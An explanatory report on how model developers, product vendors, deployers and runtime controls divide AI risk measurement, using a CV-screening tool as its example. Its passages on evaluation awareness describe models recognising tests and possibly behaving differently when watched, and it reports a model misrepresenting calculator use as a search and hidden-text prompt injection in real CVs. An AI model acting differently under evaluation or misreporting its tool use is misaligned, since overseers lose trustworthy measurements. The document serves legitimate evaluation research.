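# Dividing AI risk measurement between model developers and runtime controls

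## Who measures AI risk, and at what stage

AI risk measurement means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. Before release, the model's developers test it on prepared cases and study its inner workings. Once the system is in use, the organisations that run it collect logs, complaints and results. The developers and operators are often different companies with different information, so a risk estimate depends a good deal on who makes it.

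NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, uses a definition of risk that predates AI, combining the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. In an invented example, a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2 in every 100 qualified applicants, and 5,000 qualified people apply in a year. The expected harm is 100 lost chances of a job, and someone must then judge how bad one lost chance is. Measuring the risk therefore requires defensible numbers for how often the event happens, out of how many opportunities, and how badly it harms the person affected.

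Human recruiters also turn away good people, so the 2 per cent means little until someone has counted the recruiters' mistakes too. A count of bad events must also be divided by the number of chances for them to occur, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) show with self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. US crash reports list incidents, but a fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash, so the public reports alone can't support a comparison with human drivers. A study of Waymo's driverless cars could compare their crashes with a human benchmark because it had the mileage, 7.14 million miles. The company with the best data for the calculation also had an interest in the result, a tension that Lin and colleagues see in many deployed AI systems.

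### What each party can see

The model developer is the organisation that trains a model and has access to its training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). The system provider builds a product on a model and places it on the market. The deployer uses the AI system in its own work. EU law assigns duties to "providers" and "deployers", but a more basic difference between the roles is what each can inspect.

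A developer can examine the model's weights, search the training data and run any experiment on the model. It also knows what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal evaluations. Much of this information never leaves the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the developer often doesn't know how its model is used. For example, it may not know that a customer of a customer is scoring job applicants with the model.

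The system provider knows at least the use it designed for. It wrote the instructions that go to the model with each request, decided what happens to the answer, and can test the assembled product. But it cannot look inside the model unless the developer has published the weights. The deployer deals with the people the system affects and sometimes learns how things turned out for them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which model developers have more technical expertise and resources, while providers and deployers understand the context better.

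People outside all three organisations also measure risk. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, sort auditors by their level of access. A company's internal teams have "white-box" access to the model and its training, while outside researchers and ordinary users have "black-box" access, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. Yet these researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests missed, and Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that no single actor has complete visibility.

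The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns a task, such as measuring risk, to whoever has enough information, capability or opportunity to act on it, or substantially more than the others in the chain. This rule is sensible, but it gives no clear answer when one company has the information and another has the opportunity, as is usual when a product runs on another company's model. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops for NIST with more than 200 participants from government, industry and research. Their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, includes "Who should do monitoring?" among the questions still open after the workshops.

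Sometimes one company fills all three roles. A developer that hosts its own chatbot trains the model, builds the product and runs the service, so risk measurement is divided between its teams. One team has the weights, another writes the chatbot's standing instructions, and a third reads the complaints. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, think it unlikely that any one role knows enough about a system's whole development, because people join and leave the work at different stages. The data scientists who fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job) may not be the ones who evaluate it. Trade secrets should be less of an obstacle within one company than between two, but someone still has to pass information between the teams.

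### Measuring and controlling

A pre-deployment evaluation is any measurement of a model or system before it goes into use, and operational monitoring is any measurement during use. A runtime control is a component that checks a system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs and, unlike monitoring, can block, alter or stop them. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) makes a similar distinction between runtime guardrails, which intervene during execution, for example by denying or delaying an action, and logs, audits and incident reports, which are evidence of what happened.

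Runtime controls are easy to confuse with risk measurement because they produce data. A filter can record each item it blocks, and those records can be turned into a block rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filtering system for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by taking actions), warns that rates of allowing and blocking are not estimates of the filter's error rates. Suppose a filter blocks 30 of 3,000 CVs. It may have caught 30 cheats, or it may have blocked 30 honest people with oddly formatted CVs and let 30 cheats through. The log would look the same in both cases, and the only way to tell them apart is to check a sample of blocked and unblocked CVs against trustworthy labels.

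There are also risks that a control cannot act on. In Koch's view, a control works well when the relevant facts are observable before the action and the rule is clear-cut. In his example of a purchasing agent, "Purchases above €5,000 require human approval" easily meets this standard, but "supplier ranking should remain fair" does not, and he leaves that to design, periodic audits and human review. In hiring, a control can check one CV for hidden text. But if a tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, that pattern appears only across many decisions, and there may be nothing to block in any single one.

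### The recruitment example

For example, an employer screens job applicants with a tool bought from a vendor. The vendor built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, a large language model that can do many kinds of task. The company that trained the model is the model developer, the vendor is the system provider and the employer is the deployer.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through a system of this kind with a bank's software and compliance staff. Their pipeline has five stages:

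1. Parsing pulls structured information, such as skills and past jobs, out of CVs and job descriptions.
2. Representation learning turns that information into vectors, lists of numbers that a computer can compare.
3. Scoring measures how close each applicant's vector is to the job's, or simply has the language model give a rating.
4. Short-listing ranks the applicants by score.
5. A human recruiter makes the final decision.

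The vendor in this set-up does no further training of the model. It gets high-level documentation from the developer, while a fuller technical file goes only to regulators, and it has to account for the developer's model updates that shift the scores. The employer sees even less, only a ranked list and later the people it hired. Punzi and colleagues also give a bank as an example of the provider and a human resources department as an example of the deployer, so here too one company could hold two of the roles.

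Piorkowski and colleagues suggest asking, for each risk, at what stage someone knows enough to identify it and what that person's role is. When they put five risks of general-purpose models to a panel of five researchers, the answers were spread across three stages: defining the use, choosing the model, and building the system. The four most important risks in the recruitment example are similarly divided among different parties.

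Wrong rejections are the most basic failure of a screening tool. The developer can hardly measure them, because it doesn't know what a good candidate for this job looks like. Before release, the vendor can assemble a test set, a fixed collection of cases kept out of training, have experts mark which CVs deserve an interview, and count how often the tool disagrees. Real outcomes would be a better yardstick than expert judgment, but the employer sees them only for the people it hires. Ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome against which a tool is judged, is therefore missing for rejected applicants, the cases needed to measure wrong rejections. The employer could partly fill this gap by having recruiters read a random sample of rejected CVs without knowing the scores, but this takes staff time and replaces the outcome with an opinion.

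Unequal treatment looks easier to measure, because a tester can hold everything else fixed. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the name, and told them not to discriminate. The models showed minimal bias in a simple version of the task. When the researchers added details that a real employer would supply (a company name, a description of its culture from a public careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent), interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. Those models are no longer new, but *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a tilt towards women in five more recent ones, tested with Japanese prompts and Japanese-style CVs.

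The employer's own text brought the bias out, so a developer testing the model without it would have found little. A vendor can add realistic text to its tests, as Karvonen and Marks did, but it cannot anticipate what every customer will write. The employer has the actual text and can compare how many men and women get through, if it keeps those records. Even then, a gap might come from differences between the applicants, which the matched CVs rule out.

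Personal data can leak in two ways. The model may reproduce personal details from its training data, which only the developer can search directly; everyone else has to prompt the model many times and check its output. The product may also expose an applicant's details to someone who should not have them, which the vendor can test for before release. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that some privacy risk is foreseeable before anyone has picked a model, since a use that takes in personal information carries that risk whichever model is chosen. Monitoring for leaks in operation can itself invade privacy, because the logs that an employer or vendor would search are full of CVs. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked how to review system logs without invading people's privacy.

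The rate of manipulated CVs is the clearest example of a risk measure that needs live data. Applicants can add text that only software will read, using white letters on a white page or a one-point font. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ and found hidden text in about 1 per cent. Over 90 per cent of the hidden passages contained only extra content, such as lists of skills, rather than instructions to the model. The share of CVs with hidden text rose sharply in 2024 and then fell slightly, so one year's figure would not have held for the next. No laboratory test could have produced these results, and an employer with 500 applicants could expect only about five such CVs, too few to say much about a trend. A vendor is better placed to measure this because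 it can pool data from many customers.

Before release, the vendor can plant hidden text in test CVs to measure how often it improves a score, but the share of applicants who try the trick has to be measured in operation. The risk depends on both rates. If 1 per cent of applicants try it and it works for half of them (the half is invented), about 1 in 200 applications gets an undeserved lift.

### Two simple answers

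Testing an AI system before release harms nobody, but it cannot cover everything. With a hiring tool, for example, the model developer finishes its tests before the vendor writes its instructions, and the vendor finishes its tests before a new customer adds its careers page, so neither has tested the system that applicants use.

The other simple answer is to monitor the system in use, where the conditions are real. Rao and colleagues call for this in addition to testing before release. It is a poor substitute for that testing, because monitoring can only find harm that has already reached someone. It may not even find wrongful rejections of job applicants, because the applicant assumes that somebody else was better, the employer fills the post, and nobody files an incident report.

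## Test sets before release: what they can and cannot show

Suppose the recruitment vendor wants to know, before any employer uses its tool, how often the tool turns away people who deserve an interview. It first has to narrow a vague harm like "unfair rejection" to something a tester can count, such as CVs that the tool leaves off the shortlist even though at least two of three experienced recruiters would have invited the applicant.

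The vendor also has to decide which uses the test should cover. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), these include foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. A vendor that never thought of CVs with white text on a white page will have none in its test set.

The vendor then chooses the test cases. Ideally, it draws a random sample of real applications like those the tool will handle and keeps them from anyone who trains or tunes the tool, because a tool can do well on cases used to develop it and still do poorly on new ones.

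In an invented example, recruiters think 400 of the CVs deserve an interview, and the tool rejects 12 of them, or 3 per cent. Another 400 CVs would have given a slightly different figure, so the vendor should also report a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate at least 95 times in 100. In this example, the interval is about 1.6 to 5.2 per cent.

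The last step is to compare the result with a threshold. In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before any analysis. If the vendor's limit was 4 per cent, it should also have decided then whether the estimate or the top of the range has to fall below 4. Here the estimate is below 4 but the top of the range is not, so a vendor that chooses after seeing the results will be tempted to use the estimate, which lets it sell the tool.

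No standard recipe exists for all this, because AI systems differ so much. In August 2026 NIST published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), with a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, NIST's collective name for measuring an AI system.)

Testing of this kind suits the companies that build models and products. They know the right answers in advance, and they can rerun the same cases after every change to see whether it helped. They can ask a model for a chlorine gas recipe, or feed a hiring tool a thousand manipulated CVs, without harming anyone. They can also delay the release if they don't like the results, but they may not want to. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a race in which AI companies have strong incentives to release quickly and to do well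 on existing benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare their models.

### The zero-failure bound

Twelve failures are enough to estimate a failure rate. When testing for severe harms, testers often find no failures, but the true rate may still be above zero.

Let *p* be the chance that the system fails on any one request, and suppose the tests are independent of each other. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. How large could *p* be before a clean run becomes surprising? If "surprising" means a chance of 5 per cent, the answer comes from solving

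(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any failure rate above 3/*n* would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at a million requests |
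|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

These figures are upper limits on how often a system fails, not estimates. A system that passes 3,000 tests may never fail, but passing them does not rule out 1,000 failures a day.

How much this matters depends on the harm. A hiring tool wrongly rejects people often enough that testing it on a few hundred CVs gives a useful estimate of the error rate. With a general-purpose model that might help someone make a chemical weapon, a single failure could be too many, and even after three million tests without a failure, the model could still fail once a day in use.

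The formula also overstates how much evidence a test provides. If a vendor makes 3,000 CVs by changing the names on 30 templates, it learns much less than it would from the CVs of 3,000 separate applicants. Nobody can read three million answers, so developers use another model to grade them. If that model misses one failure in five, three million clean results provide only as much evidence as 2.4 million graded without error.

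Engineers ran into this limit long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a tester running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and concluded that statistical testing could not establish reliability at this level.

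Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester with no prior opinion of a program should conclude after watching it run without failure for some time. They found that the program has a 50:50 chance of running for as long again before it fails, so a tester who wants even odds of another billion hours without failure must first watch a billion. A tester can conclude more only with good prior reason to trust the program, and Littlewood and Strigini found that the usual reasons, such as a good development process or past success with similar products, supported only modest claims.

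They also warned that repairing a fault can introduce a new one, so the tester needs another long run without failures to trust the repair. The same is presumably true of a language model, since retraining it to fix one answer can change others.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), by the same two authors, says their basic message still holds, though cheap computing had made far longer test runs feasible. It adds that with more tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the tester can trust the "oracle", the procedure that decides if an output is right. It also denies that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can validate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Both points apply to AI. A developer can send a model millions of requests far more easily than an engineer can fly an aircraft for millions of hours, but must then rely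 on an automated grader.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An ordinary test sends each request once and records a pass or a fail, so it doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request 99 times may comply on the hundredth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. A tester can measure it by sending the same request many times, or with less computation from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. These measurements may show that a model that passed every test came close to failing many of them.

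Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a deployment larger than the test set will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises fairly regularly with the number of requests. Each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the logarithm of that probability towards zero by roughly the same factor.

As an invented example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 works one time in 1,000, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works one time in 100. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −3 and −2, so the logarithm has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be about −1.33 for 10,000 requests and −0.89 for 100,000, giving elicitation probabilities of 4.6 and 13 per cent. The tester has never seen a request that works 13 per cent of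 the time but can forecast that a deployment of 100,000 requests will include one. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test set. They justify the method with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low, the more dangerous error because it gives false comfort, in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but the probabilities were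 so small that the absolute errors stayed below 0.02.

Those figures are for the chance of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

A bad output can also become likely across many requests, even if no single request looks worrying. If requests have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, with one factor for each request. For 100,000 requests that each produce a bad output one time in 100,000, this is about 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 requests.

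All of this assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the requests the model receives in use. Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones didn't learn from their failures. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test set, so extending them to the billions that a popular service receives is still an extrapolation. The method improves on the 3/*n* rule, but it requires an additional assumption about the shape of the tail.

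### Cases that do not match the use

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate for the kind of case it contains. If real requests are of a different kind, adding test cases makes the tester more confident in an estimate that is wrong for those requests. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. In a newer example, hiring models looked fair until Karvonen and Marks added a company description.

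OpenAI has measured how much the choice of test cases matters. Its usual safety tests include Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares how well this set and a random sample of ordinary conversations predict whether a given misbehaviour will become more or less common when a new model replaces an old one. In the 13 cases where the rate in use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, Challenging Prompts got the direction right 7 times, hardly better than chance, and the random sample 12 times.

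Hard cases are worth including in a test set because a random sample of use will contain few attempts at anything catastrophic. But they are a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

### Contamination

Developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, and published test sets are on the web too. When test material gets into the training data, which is called contamination, the model can recall an answer instead of working it out.

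Most of the recent measurements come from coding tests. SWE-bench Verified is a public collection of real software bugs for a model to fix. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the bugs it identified as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the top ten systems, which fell by up to 11.8 per cent. On a related test, Multi-SWE-bench, scores fell by up to 55.9 per cent. The drop was largest for difficult bugs, which suggests models rely on memory most when they cannot solve the problem.

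The problem persists in newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that success rates fell when testers slightly changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0. The changed tasks may simply be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. The paper also found that some base models (models fresh from their first stage of training) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input, which is much harder to explain without memorisation.

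Even after exact copies of a test are deleted from the training data, paraphrases, online discussions, fragments of solutions and synthetic text based on the originals can remain, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026). Writing new questions is safer. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this by asking models to reconstruct a wrong option from a multiple-choice question. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong option, so a model that produces it has probably seen the question before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did this much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

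Test sets can also understate what a model can do. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed and traced 59.4 per cent of the failures to flaws in the tests. OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting scores on that benchmark.

These are tests of ability, but contamination should mislead safety testers in the same way. A model trained on a published list of dangerous requests, together with the proper refusals, may refuse everything on the list but still answer other dangerous requests. The recruitment vendor is less exposed to this problem because its labelled CVs have never been public. If it used a published set instead, it would have to rely on the developer to search the training data for copies.

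### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions during it. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the scandal as a warning about benchmarks that companies can manipulate. With language models, the problem can arise without anyone intending it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. The paper separates this from a model's tendency to consider, unprompted, whether it is being evaluated and to act on the answer, which is harder to measure. In the experiment, 12 models read transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and answered questions such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need.

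The result is a score called AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest scored highest.

However, small differences between models deserve little weight, because either of two effects could change the ranking. Li and colleagues found that each model tended to judge conversations with Claude as more realistic than others, and that questions chosen to bring out awareness in one model could work badly on another.

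Williams and colleagues got an even starker result with GPT-5.2, which classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

A model may recognise a test when asked whether it is in one, but never consider the question unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was undergoing an alignment test in 0.018 per cent of real conversations, 1.2 per cent of tests for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and 26.8 per cent of tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer's wishes). A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites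 Anthropic figures, based on a model's internal activity, that show signs of recognition in about 26 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems and under 1 per cent of real conversations.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for risk measurement if it changes the model's behaviour. Research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that it can, though the size and direction of the effect vary from model to model. Models that mention the test often behave more safely. But Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a test because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Testers therefore can't correct for the effect by adding a standard safety margin.

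Anthropic's concern about models recognising tests has varied by model. In the system card reporting Claude Sonnet 5's test results (2026), Anthropic says that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier ones, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic was more worried about Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. That model recognised tests built around blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind, and did not publish them in full (quoted in Willison, 2025).

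Withholding the results was reasonable, but it left readers with no figures for some of the most serious behaviours. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, three million tests without a failure show only that it rarely fails during tests.

### Tests built from real usage

One remedy for both unrealistic cases and evaluation awareness is to build the test out of things that users have really asked. Williams and colleagues do this in five steps:

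1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model, not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grader model counts the known kinds, and the resulting rates serve as forecasts.
5. After release, they make the same count on real conversations and compare.

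OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested this approach on four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

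The largest error was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

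The method was also compared with a simple forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate than this forecast on only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was not more accurate overall. Among the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate on 8. This is useful because a developer deciding on a release mainly needs to know what has got worse.

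These results are easier to believe because Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance, including the hypothesis that failed. They did improve the simulation and revise some of their forecasts after GPT-5.4 was released, but before they looked at the outcomes.

Replaying real conversations doesn't remove the limit on sample size. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a rate higher than that would take 600,000 replies in which the behaviour never appears. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and tests aimed at rare disasters. Old conversations also can't contain requests that people won't make until a more capable model exists.

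Agents are harder to simulate because the test has to reproduce the files and websites they act on. Running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When the imitator had access to the original code and past tool responses, a judge model asked to identify the real run chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

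Only the company that runs the service has its users' conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and Williams and colleagues found that it still gave useful forecasts. Those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

Neither source would help the recruitment vendor much. OpenAI's sample came from ChatGPT and left out requests made through its API, the usual route for a product built on another company's model. When the developer announces a new version of the model, the vendor can instead run last year's CVs through it, if it may lawfully keep them, and see which applicants would have got a different result. The vendor can't do this for a customer hiring in a trade it has never served, because it has no past applications to use.

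## Bias metrics before release and in operation

A bias metric is a number that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups of people. It can show a difference between groups that an average error rate hides. In the invented test above, the recruitment vendor's tool rejects 12 of 400 applicants who deserve an interview. If those 400 are 300 men and 100 women, and the tool rejects six of each, its error rate is 2 per cent for the deserving men and 6 per cent for the deserving women.

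Four metrics are enough for the hiring example. "Qualified" here means qualified according to the ground truth, which may come from expert judgment or from how people later performed.

| Metric | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | people selected from the group ÷ all applicants in the group | decisions, group membership |
| Selection-rate ratio | lower group's selection rate ÷ higher group's | decisions, group membership |
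| True-positive rate (TPR) | qualified people selected ÷ all qualified people in the group | decisions, group membership, ground truth |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people in the group | decisions, group membership, ground truth |

Fairness criteria put limits on these numbers. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, explain several of them with a bank that decides on loans. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve both groups at about the same rate. Equal opportunity requires this only among the people who would repay, so it compares true-positive rates. A stricter criterion, equalized odds, also covers false positives. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, define it with a tolerance ε, the largest gap that someone has decided to accept:

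|TPR_A − TPR_B| ≤ ε and |FPR_A − FPR_B| ≤ ε.

A familiar threshold for the selection-rate ratio is 0.8. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) mention it in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* as the kind of rule they would not prescribe for general-purpose models, because what counts as fair depends on the use.

All four metrics require enough cases in each group, especially the true-positive rate, which is calculated only from qualified people. If a tool selects 320 of 400 qualified people in a group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true-positive rate is about 76 to 84 per cent. If it selects 32 of 40, the interval is 64 to 91 per cent.

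Even a very large dataset can include too few cases to measure a difference between groups precisely. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested a model that predicts deaths after surgery on about 34,000 operations at US veterans' hospitals. The model caught a larger share of deaths among women than among men, by 8.6 percentage points, but the uncertainty interval ran from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. Fewer than one patient in twelve was a woman and about one in a hundred patients died, so the data included very few deaths among women.

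### One tool, two ratios

Suppose the hiring tool selects 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified ones, in both group A and group B. If *q* is the share of a group that is qualified, the group's selection rate is

0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*).

In the vendor's test set, 40 per cent of each group is qualified. Among the employer's applicants, 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B are qualified.

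| | Test set, each group | Employer, group A | Employer, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Selected and qualified | 32% | 32% | 16% |
| Selected but unqualified | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Selection rate | 38% | 38% | 24% |

The same model has a selection-rate ratio of 1 in the vendor's test and 0.63 at the employer, and both figures are correct. The vendor could not have calculated 0.63 before release without knowing who would apply, which depends on the job, its location and where the employer advertises.

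The employer cannot tell from a ratio of 0.63 whether the tool is at fault. Suppose 40 per cent of group B were qualified, but the tool selected only 45 per cent of them. Group B's selection rate would still be 24 per cent and the ratio 0.63, but the tool would be rejecting more than half of the group's qualified people. The employer should then fix or drop the tool, whereas if the groups really differ in their share of qualified applicants, it might do better to advertise more widely. Both parties therefore have to take measurements and compare results.

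Whoever holds labelled data usually measures the error rates first. Here that is the vendor, which paid experts to mark the CVs. The employer is the first to know the selection rates, because it gets a decision on every applicant straight away, but it may have too few applicants to estimate them precisely. With 250 people in each group, a measured selection-rate ratio of 0.63 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.83. With 50 in each, the interval is 0.34 to 1.16, so the employer can't rule out equal selection rates.

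With pools this different, no useful tool can satisfy every criterion at once. Even if the tool selected every qualified applicant in group B and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones, it would select only 28 per cent of the group. To reach 38 per cent while still selecting 80 per cent of the qualified applicants, it would have to select 27.5 per cent of group B's unqualified applicants, compared with 10 per cent of group A's. Further measurement will not settle which kind of equality matters more, so someone has to choose.

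Equal error rates are also weak evidence of fairness if the labels are biased. If the recruiters who labelled the test set underrated group B's CVs, a tool that copied their judgment would score well.

### Rejected applicants

Because the employer never sees outcomes for rejected applicants, it can't calculate true-positive rates itself.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, with 40 and 20 per cent qualified as before, and suppose interviews reliably show who is qualified. The employer interviews 380 people from group A and finds that 320 are qualified. It never meets the 80 qualified people whom the tool rejected. If 640 people in group A had been qualified and the tool had rejected half of them, the employer would still have found 320 qualified people in its interviews.

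The tool has the same error rates for both groups, but group B's pool contains more unqualified people, so more of them get through. Of the 240 people interviewed from group B, 160 are qualified, or 67 per cent, compared with 84 per cent in group A. A manager who sees only these results might wrongly conclude that the tool is too lenient towards group B.

A random sample of rejected CVs has to be large to fill this gap. Of the 760 people rejected from group B, 40 are qualified, so a sample of 100 would contain about five of them. Allowing for chance, finding five is compatible with 12 to 86 qualified people among the 760, and so with a true-positive rate between 65 and 93 per cent.

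Banks have the same problem, since they never learn whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid the loan. Hospitals are better off because they can record whether a patient caught pneumonia regardless of what the model predicted, although treatment prompted by a warning may change the outcome.

### Monitoring fairness during operation

Selection rates don't depend on outcomes, so software can update them with every decision. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues proposed this kind of monitoring in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) because complex learned components and the range of possible inputs often make it infeasible to prove a realistic system fair before use. Their later tool, FairMon, lets a user set a condition, such as a maximum gap between two groups' selection rates, and raises a warning when the data violates it.

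Baumeister and colleagues tried FairMon on a public EU database in which large online platforms must report their moderation decisions. For the Google Play Store in December 2025, they compared the share of decisions made by software rather than a person in each language. The share was consistently above 90 per cent for Italian and English content. For German it frequently fell below 80 per cent, but it approached 100 per cent at weekends. This may mean that human moderators for some languages are scarce. The monitor had no ground truth, so the comparison doesn't show whether German speakers got worse decisions. The test shows that outsiders can monitor a company's system if the company has to publish its decisions.

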